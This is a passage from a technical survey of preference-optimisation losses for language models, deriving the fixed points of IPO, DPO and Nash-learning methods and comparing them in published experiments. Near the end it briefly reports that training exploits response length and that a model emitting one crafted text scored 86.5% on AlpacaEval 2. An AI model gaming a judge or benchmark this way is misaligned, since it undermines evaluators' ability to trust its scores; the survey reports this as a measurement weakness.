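On average, each training step also matches a step of self-play. Expanding the square in the IPO loss gives

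E[h²] − E[h(y_w, y_l)]/τ + a constant,

where the sampled pairs count as fixed data when computing the gradient. Averaging ½h² over the policy's own pairs gives twice the gradient of the KL divergence, as derived earlier, so E[h²] gives four times that gradient. In the other term, a response y is the preferred one with probability p(y ≻ π) and the rejected one otherwise, so its average contribution is (2p(y ≻ π) − 1)·∇log π(y). The two responses in a pair together give four times the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, π̄. The full gradient is therefore

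−(4/τ)·∇[p(π ≻ π̄) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

A training step descends this gradient, so it raises the policy's payoff in the regularised game against a copy of itself. Nash-MD-PG does the same when α = 0.

Tiapkin and colleagues show that the match holds even for a single sampled pair. Apart from scaling and clipping, online IPO's gradient is a standard policy-gradient estimate in which each response serves as the baseline for the other. Online IPO is therefore a form of reinforcement learning, although it looks like supervised learning on labelled pairs. Its gradient may be less noisy than Nash-MD-PG's because it uses both responses, but this depends on the network and the preference model.

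### Why online DPO settles elsewhere

Sampling DPO's pairs from the current policy doesn't lead to the Nash equilibrium. The online DPO gradient vanishes when, for every response y, the win rate p(y ≻ π) equals the average of σ(βh(y, y')) over responses y' from the policy. At the Nash equilibrium, τh(y, y') equals the difference in win rates, p(y ≻ π) − p(y' ≻ π). If β = τ and there are only two responses, y₁ and y₂, with a share p of raters preferring y₁, both conditions hold only when p = σ(p − ½), which is true only for p = ½.

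If 80% of raters prefer y₁, for example, the difference in win rates is 0.3, and σ(0.3) is only 57%. Online DPO widens the margin until σ(βh) reaches 80%. At β = τ = 0.1, this happens at a margin of 13.9, while the equilibrium margin is 3. Setting β to 4.6τ would make the two margins equal for this pair, but a 99% preference would require β = 9.4τ, so no single coefficient works for every pair.

Online DPO still has a sensible target if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because the RLHF optimum is then a stationary point. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, playing each move with equal probability is both the Nash equilibrium and a stationary point of online DPO.

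### IPO-MD and its mixture

Nash-MD mixes the reference policy into the opponent, and IPO-MD does the same with IPO's data. Both responses in each pair come from the mixture

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−α)·π_ref(y)^α.

At α = 0 this is online IPO, and at α = 1 it is IPO with μ = π_ref. The IPO result applies to any source of pairs that covers the same responses as the reference policy, so the fixed point is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ m)/τ).

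The policy is then the best reply to its own mixture with the reference policy. Nash-MD-PG has the same fixed point for the same constant α, but it updates the probabilities of responses sampled from the policy, while IPO-MD updates the probabilities of responses sampled from the mixture. The paper's formula for the IPO-MD gradient omits a term because it ignores how the mixture's normalising constant changes with the policy, but the fixed point doesn't depend on that formula.

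At this fixed point, the mixture is itself a Nash equilibrium. Raising both sides of the condition to the power 1 − α and multiplying by π_ref(y)^α gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((1 − α)·p(y ≻ m)/τ),

which is the equilibrium condition for a regularisation strength of τ/(1 − α). The paper's best settings for IPO-MD were τ = 1 and α = 0.125, so the mixture solves the game with a strength of 1.14. A small α therefore changes the game only slightly.

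In practice, IPO-MD uses the same token-by-token approximation of the mixture as Nash-MD. The policy then settles at the best response to that approximation, so the relation to the equilibrium with regularization strength τ/(1 − α) is only approximate.

### Losses that start from the previous policy

Other methods train in rounds and measure each round's change from the policy at the end of the previous round, π_t. Rosset and colleagues proposed Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) in 2024. Wu and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and Zhang and colleagues' Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) followed the same year. One equation describes the targets of all these methods:

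log[π(y)/a(y)] − log[π(y')/a(y')] = [p(y ≻ o) − p(y' ≻ o)]/β.

The left side is the usual margin with an anchor a in place of π_ref. On the right, o is the opponent, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

| Method | Anchor a | Opponent o | How the loss fits the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | π_ref | μ | squared loss on pairs |
| Online IPO | π_ref | current policy | squared loss on pairs |
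| IPO-MD | π_ref | mixture of current policy and π_ref | squared loss on pairs |
| DNO | π_t | π_t | logistic loss on pairs |
| SPPO | π_t | π_t | squared loss on single responses |
| INPO | mixture of π_t and π_ref | π_t | squared loss on pairs |

For the three IPO methods, β is simply τ.

DNO estimates each response's win rate against π_t. Let d be the difference between the two win rates, and h_t the margin measured from π_t. As Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, set it out, the DNO loss is

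−σ(d)·log σ(βh_t) − σ(−d)·log σ(−βh_t).

This is the DPO loss averaged over both orders of the pair, with weights σ(d) and σ(−d). It is lowest at h_t = d/β, so DNO keeps DPO's logistic function but has a finite target.

SPPO fits one response at a time, with the loss

(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − [p(y ≻ π_t) − ½]/β)².

Subtracting ½ replaces the normalising constant, which would cancel in a pairwise loss. The replacement is accurate for small updates because π_t wins against itself half the time on average. SPPO isn't contrastive because it is a regression on win rates.

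INPO keeps a link to the original reference policy. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, describe its target as a mirror-descent step in the regularised game. In the notation above, the anchor is

a(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/β)·π_ref(y)^(τ/β).

Nash-MD uses the same kind of mixture, but the mixture is also its opponent, while INPO's opponent is π_t. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from π_t, single votes can replace the win rates, as in IPO, and the loss is (h_a − 1/(2β))², where h_a is the margin measured from the anchor.

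The choice of anchor determines which game the method solves. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, so that the win rates differ by 0.3 against any opponent, and let β = 0.2. DNO adds 1.5 to the margin in every round, so after three rounds the margin is 4.5 above the original reference's and still growing. With τ = 0.1, INPO halves the old margin before adding 1.5, so its margins are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63 after the first three rounds and approach 3, the margin at the regularised equilibrium. DNO and SPPO target the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, so only the number of rounds limits how far they move from the original model.

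The guarantees for DNO and SPPO cover the average of all the policies in a run. INPO has a guarantee for the final policy, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it assumes the policies stay close to the reference throughout training, which nobody has verified.

### How practical DNO becomes iterative DPO

Estimating win rates for every response takes a lot of computation, so Rosset and colleagues also proposed a practical version, DNO-Prct. In each round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a stronger teacher model adds one, and an annotator model scores them all. The developer keeps only pairs with a large difference in score, adds some pairs from earlier rounds, and trains on them with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy.

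Replacing DNO's loss with DPO's is an approximation. A difference in win rates can't exceed 1, so DNO's weight on the preferred order, σ(d), can't exceed 73%. Multiplying both d and β by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged but moves the weights towards 0 and 1. With a constant of 5, the weight becomes 99% for d = 1, but only 82% for d = 0.3. DNO-Prct therefore discards pairs with small d and rounds the weight on the rest up to 1. The resulting loss, −log σ(βh_t), keeps falling as h_t grows, so it has no target margin like DNO's, and the number of training steps determines how far each pair moves.

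The scores also weaken DNO-Prct's link to Nash learning. In DNO's theory, a response's win rate depends on the opponent, which lets the algorithm react to cyclic preferences. DNO-Prct's annotator instead grades responses on a fixed rubric, so the scores for one prompt always form a consistent ranking and do not depend on the current policy's win rate. DNO-Prct is therefore closer to DPO with repeated sampling and an AI grader than to a search for an equilibrium.

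### An independent test of DNO

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented DNO-Prct from its published description and applied it to two small open models. They split about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts across three rounds. In each round, the model wrote five responses per prompt, GPT-4o supplied a sixth, and GPT-4o scored all six from 0 to 6. A preferred response needed a score of at least 5 and usually a lead of at least two points.

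The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which statistically adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers. Against GPT-4o's answers, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Training with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's existing pairs gave 37.0% and 7.1%, respectively.

GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, scored the training data, supplied the baseline answers and judged the final comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from sounding more like GPT-4o. When a larger model from the student's own family scored the responses instead, the gain was 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral, but GPT-4o was still the judge. Average response length rose from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. These responses are well beyond the lengths for which anyone has checked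 that the length adjustment works.

The ablations used Llama in a separate set of runs:

| Version of DNO-Prct | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's response always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs in which the teacher's response scored higher | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

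The version without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint. A matching run with those pairs reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.9% and a raw win rate of 45.1%. Most of the other changes barely affected the raw win rate, so the apparent benefit of the full procedure comes mainly from the length adjustment. The full procedure also produced the longest responses in the table, averaging 5,324 characters.

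In 2024, Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, so chance could explain some of these differences. In their separate test of the minimum score difference, a minimum of two points gave 37.7%, over six percentage points below the full procedure in the table, which used the same minimum. That gap is as large as several of the ablation effects, although the two runs used different training scripts and the test capped the number of steps. Varying the minimum from one to five points changed the result by at most 2.4 percentage points, and varying the number of responses sampled per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1.

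The experiment supports repeated sampling and grading as a way to improve small models under this judge, but provides little evidence about Nash equilibria. Tsai and colleagues note that they evaluated individual checkpoints, whereas the theory's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, and that they didn't test inconsistent preferences. They also kept β at 0.1, although the rescaling argument calls for a larger coefficient than the original theory does.

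### Why self-play can circle the equilibrium

Online IPO's only stationary point is the Nash equilibrium, but its updates can still circle that point, as repeated best responses do in rock-paper-scissors. In that game, without a KL penalty, each update to the log-probabilities near the equilibrium is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium.

In a two-dimensional example, the equilibrium is at (0, 0), the policy starts at (1, 0), and each update is half as long as the distance between them. A self-play update moves the policy to (1, 0.5), which increases its distance from the equilibrium from 1 to 1.12, so the policy spirals outwards over repeated updates. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which can stop the spiral if the penalty is strong enough for the step size.

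Tiapkin and colleagues prove that online IPO converges for policies with shared parameters if τ is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how much a change in the parameters can change the policy. They also assume that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best reply. With exact gradients, the policy's shortfall in the game then shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With sampled gradients, their proof requires batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps taken. They leave open whether the threshold is necessary or just a product of the proof.

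### Extragradient updates

Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) uses the self-play update only to find a trial point. It then computes a new update at the trial point and applies it to the starting point. In the example, the update at the trial point (1, 0.5) is (−0.25, 0.5), so the policy moves from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5). Its distance to the equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.90, and the policy spirals inwards.

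For policies with a separate score for each response, Zhou and colleagues prove that after T updates with step size η

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T·KL(π* ‖ π_0) + a noise term,

where π* is the regularised equilibrium. The noise term is zero if the win rates are exact. Otherwise it is a constant proportional to the variance of the estimation errors, which must average to zero. With exact win rates, a uniform reference policy and a small enough τ, the final policy also comes within ε of the unregularised equilibrium after a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε, for a given step size. Here ε is the duality gap, which is the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy minus the policy's own win rate against that opponent.

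The theorem doesn't show that EGPO is faster than Nash-MD for language models, even though EGPO's bound shrinks exponentially and Nash-MD's shrinks only as 1/T. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. With a million responses and τ = 0.1, EGPO's bound takes about 14 million updates to halve. By then, Nash-MD's bound, which doesn't depend on N, would be about 0.00006. Language models have far more than a million possible responses, so EGPO's bound would shrink even more slowly for them.

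EGPO can use an IPO-style loss for both of its updates. The loss compares two responses, y and y', with a third, y'', from the opponent, and fits the margin to [I(y, y'') − I(y', y'')]/τ, where I is 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. In theory, y and y' are drawn uniformly from all possible responses, but almost all of those would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sampled from the current policy at a high temperature instead. With 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the next-best method. The preference model used in training was also the judge, so these win rates are a fair measure of how well EGPO solves that model's game, but not of what people would prefer.

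### Proximal updates

Nash Prox makes each round's game easier to solve by adding a second KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. This keeps self-play stable within the round, and the penalty is then measured from the new policy in the next round. If the second penalty has strength τ', the proven bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ/(2τ') per round, down to a floor set by how accurately each round's game is solved. With τ' = 10τ, which Tiapkin and colleagues used in a synthetic game, the bound shrinks by about 5% per round.

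The guarantee applies to the final policy and no longer requires a minimum τ, but it still requires the assumption about gradients. That assumption holds for policies with a separate score for each response and for some well-behaved parametrisations, up to an approximation error, but a language model may not satisfy it.

The practical version replaces separate rounds with a slow-moving average of the policy's parameters. In the earlier table's notation, the anchor is a mixture of this average and π_ref, and the opponent is the current policy. INPO's anchor has the same form, but its opponent stays fixed for a whole round.

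In the synthetic game, which used neural-network policies, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium. EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training, and online DPO diverged. The methods differed less when applied to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger Gemma model preferred Nash Prox's responses to online IPO's 56% of the time and to online DPO's 53% of the time. It also preferred online DPO's responses to online IPO's 53% of the time, so having the Nash equilibrium as its stationary point didn't give online IPO an advantage over online DPO in this test.

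### Optimistic updates without regularisation

A KL penalty stabilises self-play but changes the solution. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update, a method without this penalty. Like EGPO, it takes a trial step first, but it reuses the previous update for that step, so it needs only one new set of win rates per update.

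The final policy provably converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the original game, after an initial phase that can be long. The proof assumes exact win rates, a separate score for each response, a small enough step size, and an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability.

That last assumption is very restrictive. In such an equilibrium, every response must win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, since otherwise the policy would do better by dropping the weaker ones. A balanced cycle meets this condition, but adding a response that loses to all the others, or one that beats them all, breaks it. Language models can always produce nonsense that loses to everything else, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Chen and colleagues tested the method on games with 10 and 100 responses and did not fine-tune a language model.

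### Responses that training never samples

These convergence results assume that the algorithm can estimate the win rates it needs. In practice, training provides information only about sampled responses. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ, because the reference policy too rarely produces an important response. With fewer than roughly e^(1/(4τ)) samples, INPO is likely to stay far from the equilibrium.

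At τ = 0.01, this is about 70 billion samples. Nan and colleagues used τ = 0.0025 in their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and at that value the number of samples has 44 digits. INPO still raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.8% to 53.7% in three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to whether INPO improves a typical model, though a model can improve a great deal without being near an equilibrium.

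Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds a term that keeps each new policy near the last one, and a separate explorer that looks for responses where the policy is still uncertain given the data. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, but in the theoretical version the number of comparisons needed in round t grows as t³.

Direct ENPO, a version that uses less compute, scored 52.0% at INPO's default step size, slightly below INPO. With steps eight times as large, it reached 58.3%, while INPO fell to 30.2%, below the original model. These scores are averages over three training runs. The comparison changes both the stabilising term and the exploration, so either could explain why Direct ENPO tolerates larger steps.

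### Solving a small game for each prompt

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and look for an equilibrium among a few of its responses. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, propose Best-of-Nash, which samples N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to compare every pair (28 comparisons per prompt when N is 8), and solves the resulting game by linear programming. It then draws the answer from the equilibrium mixture.

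A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic updates and returns the average of all its policies. Averaging policies is impractical in training, but it is easy here because each policy is a list of N probabilities. This setting therefore doesn't need an algorithm whose final policy converges, the goal that motivated much of the work on training methods.

Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap of Best-of-Nash by 3εC, where ε is now the preference model's typical error on pairs from the reference policy. C measures how poorly that policy covers the possible responses, and equals one divided by the probability of its least likely response. With 1,000 equally likely responses and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 30, although the gap can't exceed 1. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on ε and C in the worst case.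 Nevertheless, both algorithms matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on Reddit summaries.

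## Which loss works best in practice?

When developers tune the regularisation strength separately for each loss, DPO, IPO and the hinge loss perform about equally well on a fixed set of pairs. Results depend more on whether the pairs come from the policy being trained and whether a separate preference model labels them. The evidence is limited because most comparisons use another language model as judge, few include a hinge loss, and the best-tuned ones test models of at most 14 billion parameters.

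### Offline comparisons from 2024

Tang and colleagues tested the six losses of their GPO framework on summarisation, and policies trained with each loss reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. They measured win rate against a fixed baseline policy, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model trained to stand in for the true judge. For every loss they tried a range of β values and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

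The best β was near 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and near 10 for the others, which fits the stronger regularisation of the squared losses. But when PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries instead, every loss did best with β between about 0.1 and 1, and choosing a good β mattered more than choosing a loss.

A second study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), focused on over-optimisation. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge loss with seven values of β for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Over-optimisation occurred with all three losses. With weak regularisation, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate a quarter of the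 way through a single pass over the data and then got worse.

IPO was the most robust of the three losses. It reached lower KL divergences than the other two at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no decline with it. Part of this advantage comes from notation, because Rafailov and colleagues wrote the IPO loss as (βh − 1)², which restrains the policy twice as strongly as DPO near the reference when β is the same. A run that stays close to the reference can't show a decline that only begins further away. The result therefore shows that IPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β, but it is weaker evidence that IPO produces better summaries at a given KL divergence.

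To describe the rise and fall, they borrowed a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

win rate ≈ d·(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve has one peak, at d = e^(a/b − 1). It fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a single hump more than they support this formula.

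Training statistics didn't help locate the peak in win rate. For DPO and the hinge loss, neither the loss nor the reward accuracy correlated much with the win rate. For IPO, reward accuracy and win rate were slightly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer has to generate responses and compare them to know when to stop training.

In a third set of results, from the SimPO paper, DPO scored clearly higher than IPO on chat. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reuses these scores as baselines. The SLiC-HF runs used the original loss, including its cross-entropy term. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

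| Test | Model | Fine-tuned only | SLiC-HF | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral 7B | 8.4% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B | 6.2% | 12.3% | 18.2% | 14.4% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 33.7% | 21.8% | 27.1% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 46.3% | 48.8% | 38.7% | 22.7% |

The ranking changes completely on maths. SLiC-HF improved on the fine-tuned model in both cases, while DPO and IPO made it worse. SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term plausibly explains this, because it keeps good answers probable while the contrastive term changes the model's style.

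### Better-tuned comparisons

DPO's lead over IPO on chat disappeared with more careful tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight preference losses, including DPO and IPO but no hinge loss. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β in combination with several learning rates. For chat, they fine-tuned on UltraChat dialogues and then trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. According to Tsai and colleagues, the open model Zephyr popularised this recipe with DPO.

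The table gives the best run for each loss. GPT-4o judged the summaries against 500 reference summaries. The maths score is the average share of correct answers over six benchmarks. The β for IPO is the τ of the original IPO loss.

| Task | Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | IPO | Best β for DPO | Best τ for IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
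| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 26.8% | 28.2% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Maths | Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Maths | Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The largest difference is 1.4 percentage points, on chat with the 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging each loss's three best settings reduces it to 0.9 points. On MT-Bench, another chat test, DPO scored slightly higher with the same model (5.31 against 5.22 out of 10). The maths results are stronger evidence because they depend on correct answers rather than a judge's taste.

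The best coefficients help to explain why the two losses behave so similarly on chat. At τ = 0.001, IPO's target margin is 500. When a pair's margin has reached 100, IPO still widens it at 80% of the initial strength, and DPO at β = 0.003 still widens it at 85%. Both losses therefore push almost every pair about equally hard, and their theoretical differences, IPO's target and DPO's slowly fading tail, have little effect. A hinge loss with β = 0.003 would also behave this way, since its threshold is 333. With coefficients this small, the policy's movement is limited mostly by the learning rate and the length of training.

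Gorbatovski and colleagues did find a difference between two families of losses. DPO, IPO and two others depend on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The other four contain terms that push each response's score up or down separately. On chat with the 8-billion-parameter model, the first family scored 5.1 points higher on average, and none of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four gives a larger gap. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 0.5 points.

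Their explanation is that adding the same amount to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, so a loss on the difference doesn't encourage such shifts. A loss on separate scores does, so the model uses part of its limited capacity to move all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. In a toy experiment, the gap appeared only for networks of intermediate size. Very small networks couldn't learn the harder pairs under either kind of loss, and larger ones had more capacity than they needed.

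### Settings that can outweigh the choice of loss

#### The range of β

A fair comparison needs a separate search over β or τ for each loss, and the search has to include small enough values. In the table, the best β for DPO was between 2 and 10 times the best τ for IPO, so the matching rule τ = β/4 gives a reasonable starting point but doesn't replace a search. If a search for IPO goes no lower than τ = 0.01, the target margin can't exceed 50, a tenth of the target that worked best on chat. Such a search could make IPO look worse than DPO, and may explain some of the disagreement between published results.

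Other methods are equally sensitive to hyperparameters. Tsai and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for SPPO and online DPO, and both methods produced models that scored lower than the starting model. The researchers rightly drew no conclusion about either method.

#### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The original IPO loss sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. An implementation can instead divide each response's sum by its length, which changes the meaning of τ. With averages, τ = 0.1 sets a target margin of 5. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that equals a summed margin of 1,000, which is the target τ = 0.0005 sets with sums. Copying τ between the two kinds of implementation would therefore change the target 200-fold in this example.

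Averaging also changes how much each response affects the margin. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.1 adds 30 to the summed margin, while lowering that of every rejected token by 0.1 adds 10. With averages, each change adds 0.1. Averaging removes the extra influence of long responses, but IPO's derivation from win rates no longer applies because it requires the probabilities of whole responses.

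Gorbatovski and colleagues kept each method's original choice of summing or averaging, so DPO and IPO used sums, while SimPO and ORPO, two methods without a reference policy, used averages. On chat with the 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored 27.7% and ORPO 28.3%, close to IPO's 28.2%. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, but it shows no sign of a large advantage for either choice once the coefficients suit it.

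#### Length

Rafailov and colleagues tested how far DPO training relies on length by measuring how well a response's length alone predicted the implicit reward. Length predicted the reward better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better under strong regularisation than under weak. They interpret this to mean that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, learns the simplest feature first.

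They also added a length penalty to the DPO loss. The policy still over-optimised, perhaps more than before, so length isn't the only flaw that training can exploit. Similarly, length-controlled win rates correct for length but not for other ways to influence a judge. Tsai and colleagues point to a 2025 study in which a model that always returned the same specially crafted text reached 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so differences of one or two points on that benchmark are a poor basis for choosing a loss.

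### Online comparisons

IPO's clearest win comes from training on fresh samples. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, with a 3-billion-parameter preference model to label its samples. It tried five values of τ for each loss, picked the checkpoint that did best against a fixed policy trained by reinforcement learning, and repeated the best setting with three random seeds. PaLM 2 then compared every pairing of seeds on 2,000 articles.

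| Method | Win rate against online DPO | Against online SLiC | Against Nash-MD-PG | Against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between seeds. Online DPO and SLiC (here with the normalised hinge) also performed about equally well.

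DPO's trouble with unanimous votes can't explain IPO's lead in this experiment, because DPO also had a finite target margin. The preference model gave a probability for each pair, and the researchers used it to weight the pair's two possible orders. At small values of τ, online IPO and online DPO did about equally well against the reinforcement learning policy. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less even, because the researchers chose that baseline after only 10,000 steps, while the other methods could use any checkpoint up to 30,000.

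IPO's lead may not extend beyond this setting, since online DPO slightly outperformed online IPO in Tiapkin and colleagues' later test with a larger model. The two studies used different models, tasks and judges, so neither online nor offline training has a settled winner.

### Why fresh pairs help

The source of the pairs has a more consistent effect. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the source in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The offline version trained on recorded pairs, while the online version used the same pairs to train a preference model, which then labelled the policy's own samples. On four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online version reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Tuning doesn't explain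 this advantage, because the researchers tuned only the offline version's settings.

The gap is surprising because both versions start from the same human judgements. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including that online data covers a wider range of responses and that the recorded responses are too poor, but neither of these explained the gap convincingly. It also persisted with larger policies and with a non-contrastive loss.

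Offline training produced policies that were better at picking the preferred response from a recorded pair but wrote worse responses. The offline loss trains a policy to rank other models' texts, and the policy can improve at that without changing what it writes. Online pairs contain responses that the policy is likely to produce, so its current errors can appear in the training data and be ranked below better responses. Of the changes that Tang and colleagues made to the offline data, only generating responses close to those of the starting policy worked.

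Developers may not need new samples at every step. Tsai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lanchantin and colleagues, who updated the model generating the responses only every few steps. This worked as well as fully online training and much better than offline training.

### The part played by the preference model

Online training also usually differs from offline DPO by adding a separate model to judge the samples. Zhang and colleagues argue that this model accounts for much of the advantage. They ran controlled experiments with Pythia models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. In place of human raters, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training pairs according to Bradley–Terry and judged the final policies.

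Zhang and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit preference model, training both on the same pairs from the same starting model. The explicit model replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. It was consistently more accurate at finding the best and worst of between 2 and 16 generated responses, and it came closer to the true preference probabilities. The probability result needs some caution because the formula they print for the implicit probabilities in this comparison leaves out β, which would make those probabilities far too extreme if the code did the same. The ranking test doesn't depend on β.

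To test whether the explicit model's better predictions of preferences were enough by themselves, they used its probabilities in offline training, which generates no new responses. Their method, DP3O, mixes the ordinary DPO loss with a version that weights both orders of each recorded pair by those probabilities. The table gives the average of two win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, one against the fine-tuned model and one against the preferred responses in the data.

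| Method | Original labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| Robust DPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| Reward distillation (Fisch and colleagues) | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO was still almost five points ahead of DP3O, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The remaining gap may come from training on the policy's own responses, so this result complements Tang and colleagues' findings. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

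The explicit model's advantage comes from a restriction, since passing a dataset through a model can't add information to it. An explicit model reduces each response to one score through a small final layer, whereas DPO's implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token. When Zhang and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random, the implicit model could memorise them completely, while the explicit model stayed at chance. DPO can therefore more easily fit noise in a particular dataset.

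### Label smoothing and noise

The same table includes conservative and robust DPO, which are based on label smoothing. Both methods need an assumed share of wrong labels, which Zhang and colleagues set to 30%. On the original labels, both did worse than plain DPO. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, robust DPO scored almost six points higher than plain DPO, while conservative DPO scored almost seven points lower.

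This is the opposite of what we would expect from the loss functions for data with one vote per pair, since robust DPO pushes margins up without limit while conservative DPO stops them at a finite value. Training for a single pass over the data was probably too short for the margins to grow excessively. Every method also used β = 0.05, with no adjustment for conservative DPO's extra regularisation, so conservative DPO might have done better with a smaller β.

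At the highest noise level, with 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO ended up worse than the model it started from. The preference model had learned little, but each round still used it to pick the best and worst of eight responses, and training treated those picks as certain. DP3O kept the preference model's probabilities, so uncertain preferences produced a weak training signal instead of a wrong one.

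### What to infer for different kinds of data

For clean data with a consistent ranking of responses, the experiments give no reason to prefer one margin-based loss over another. DPO is a sensible default because it is simple and widely available. A developer with more compute will probably gain more by training a preference model and labelling fresh samples than by replacing DPO's logistic function.

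No experiment here compares DPO, IPO and the hinge loss under controlled label noise with each loss tuned separately. The results of Zhang and colleagues favour soft labels from an explicit preference model. Robust DPO is a less demanding option if the developer has a reasonable estimate of the error rate. A preference model's accuracy is worth checking on pairs with trusted labels before using the model for several rounds of training.

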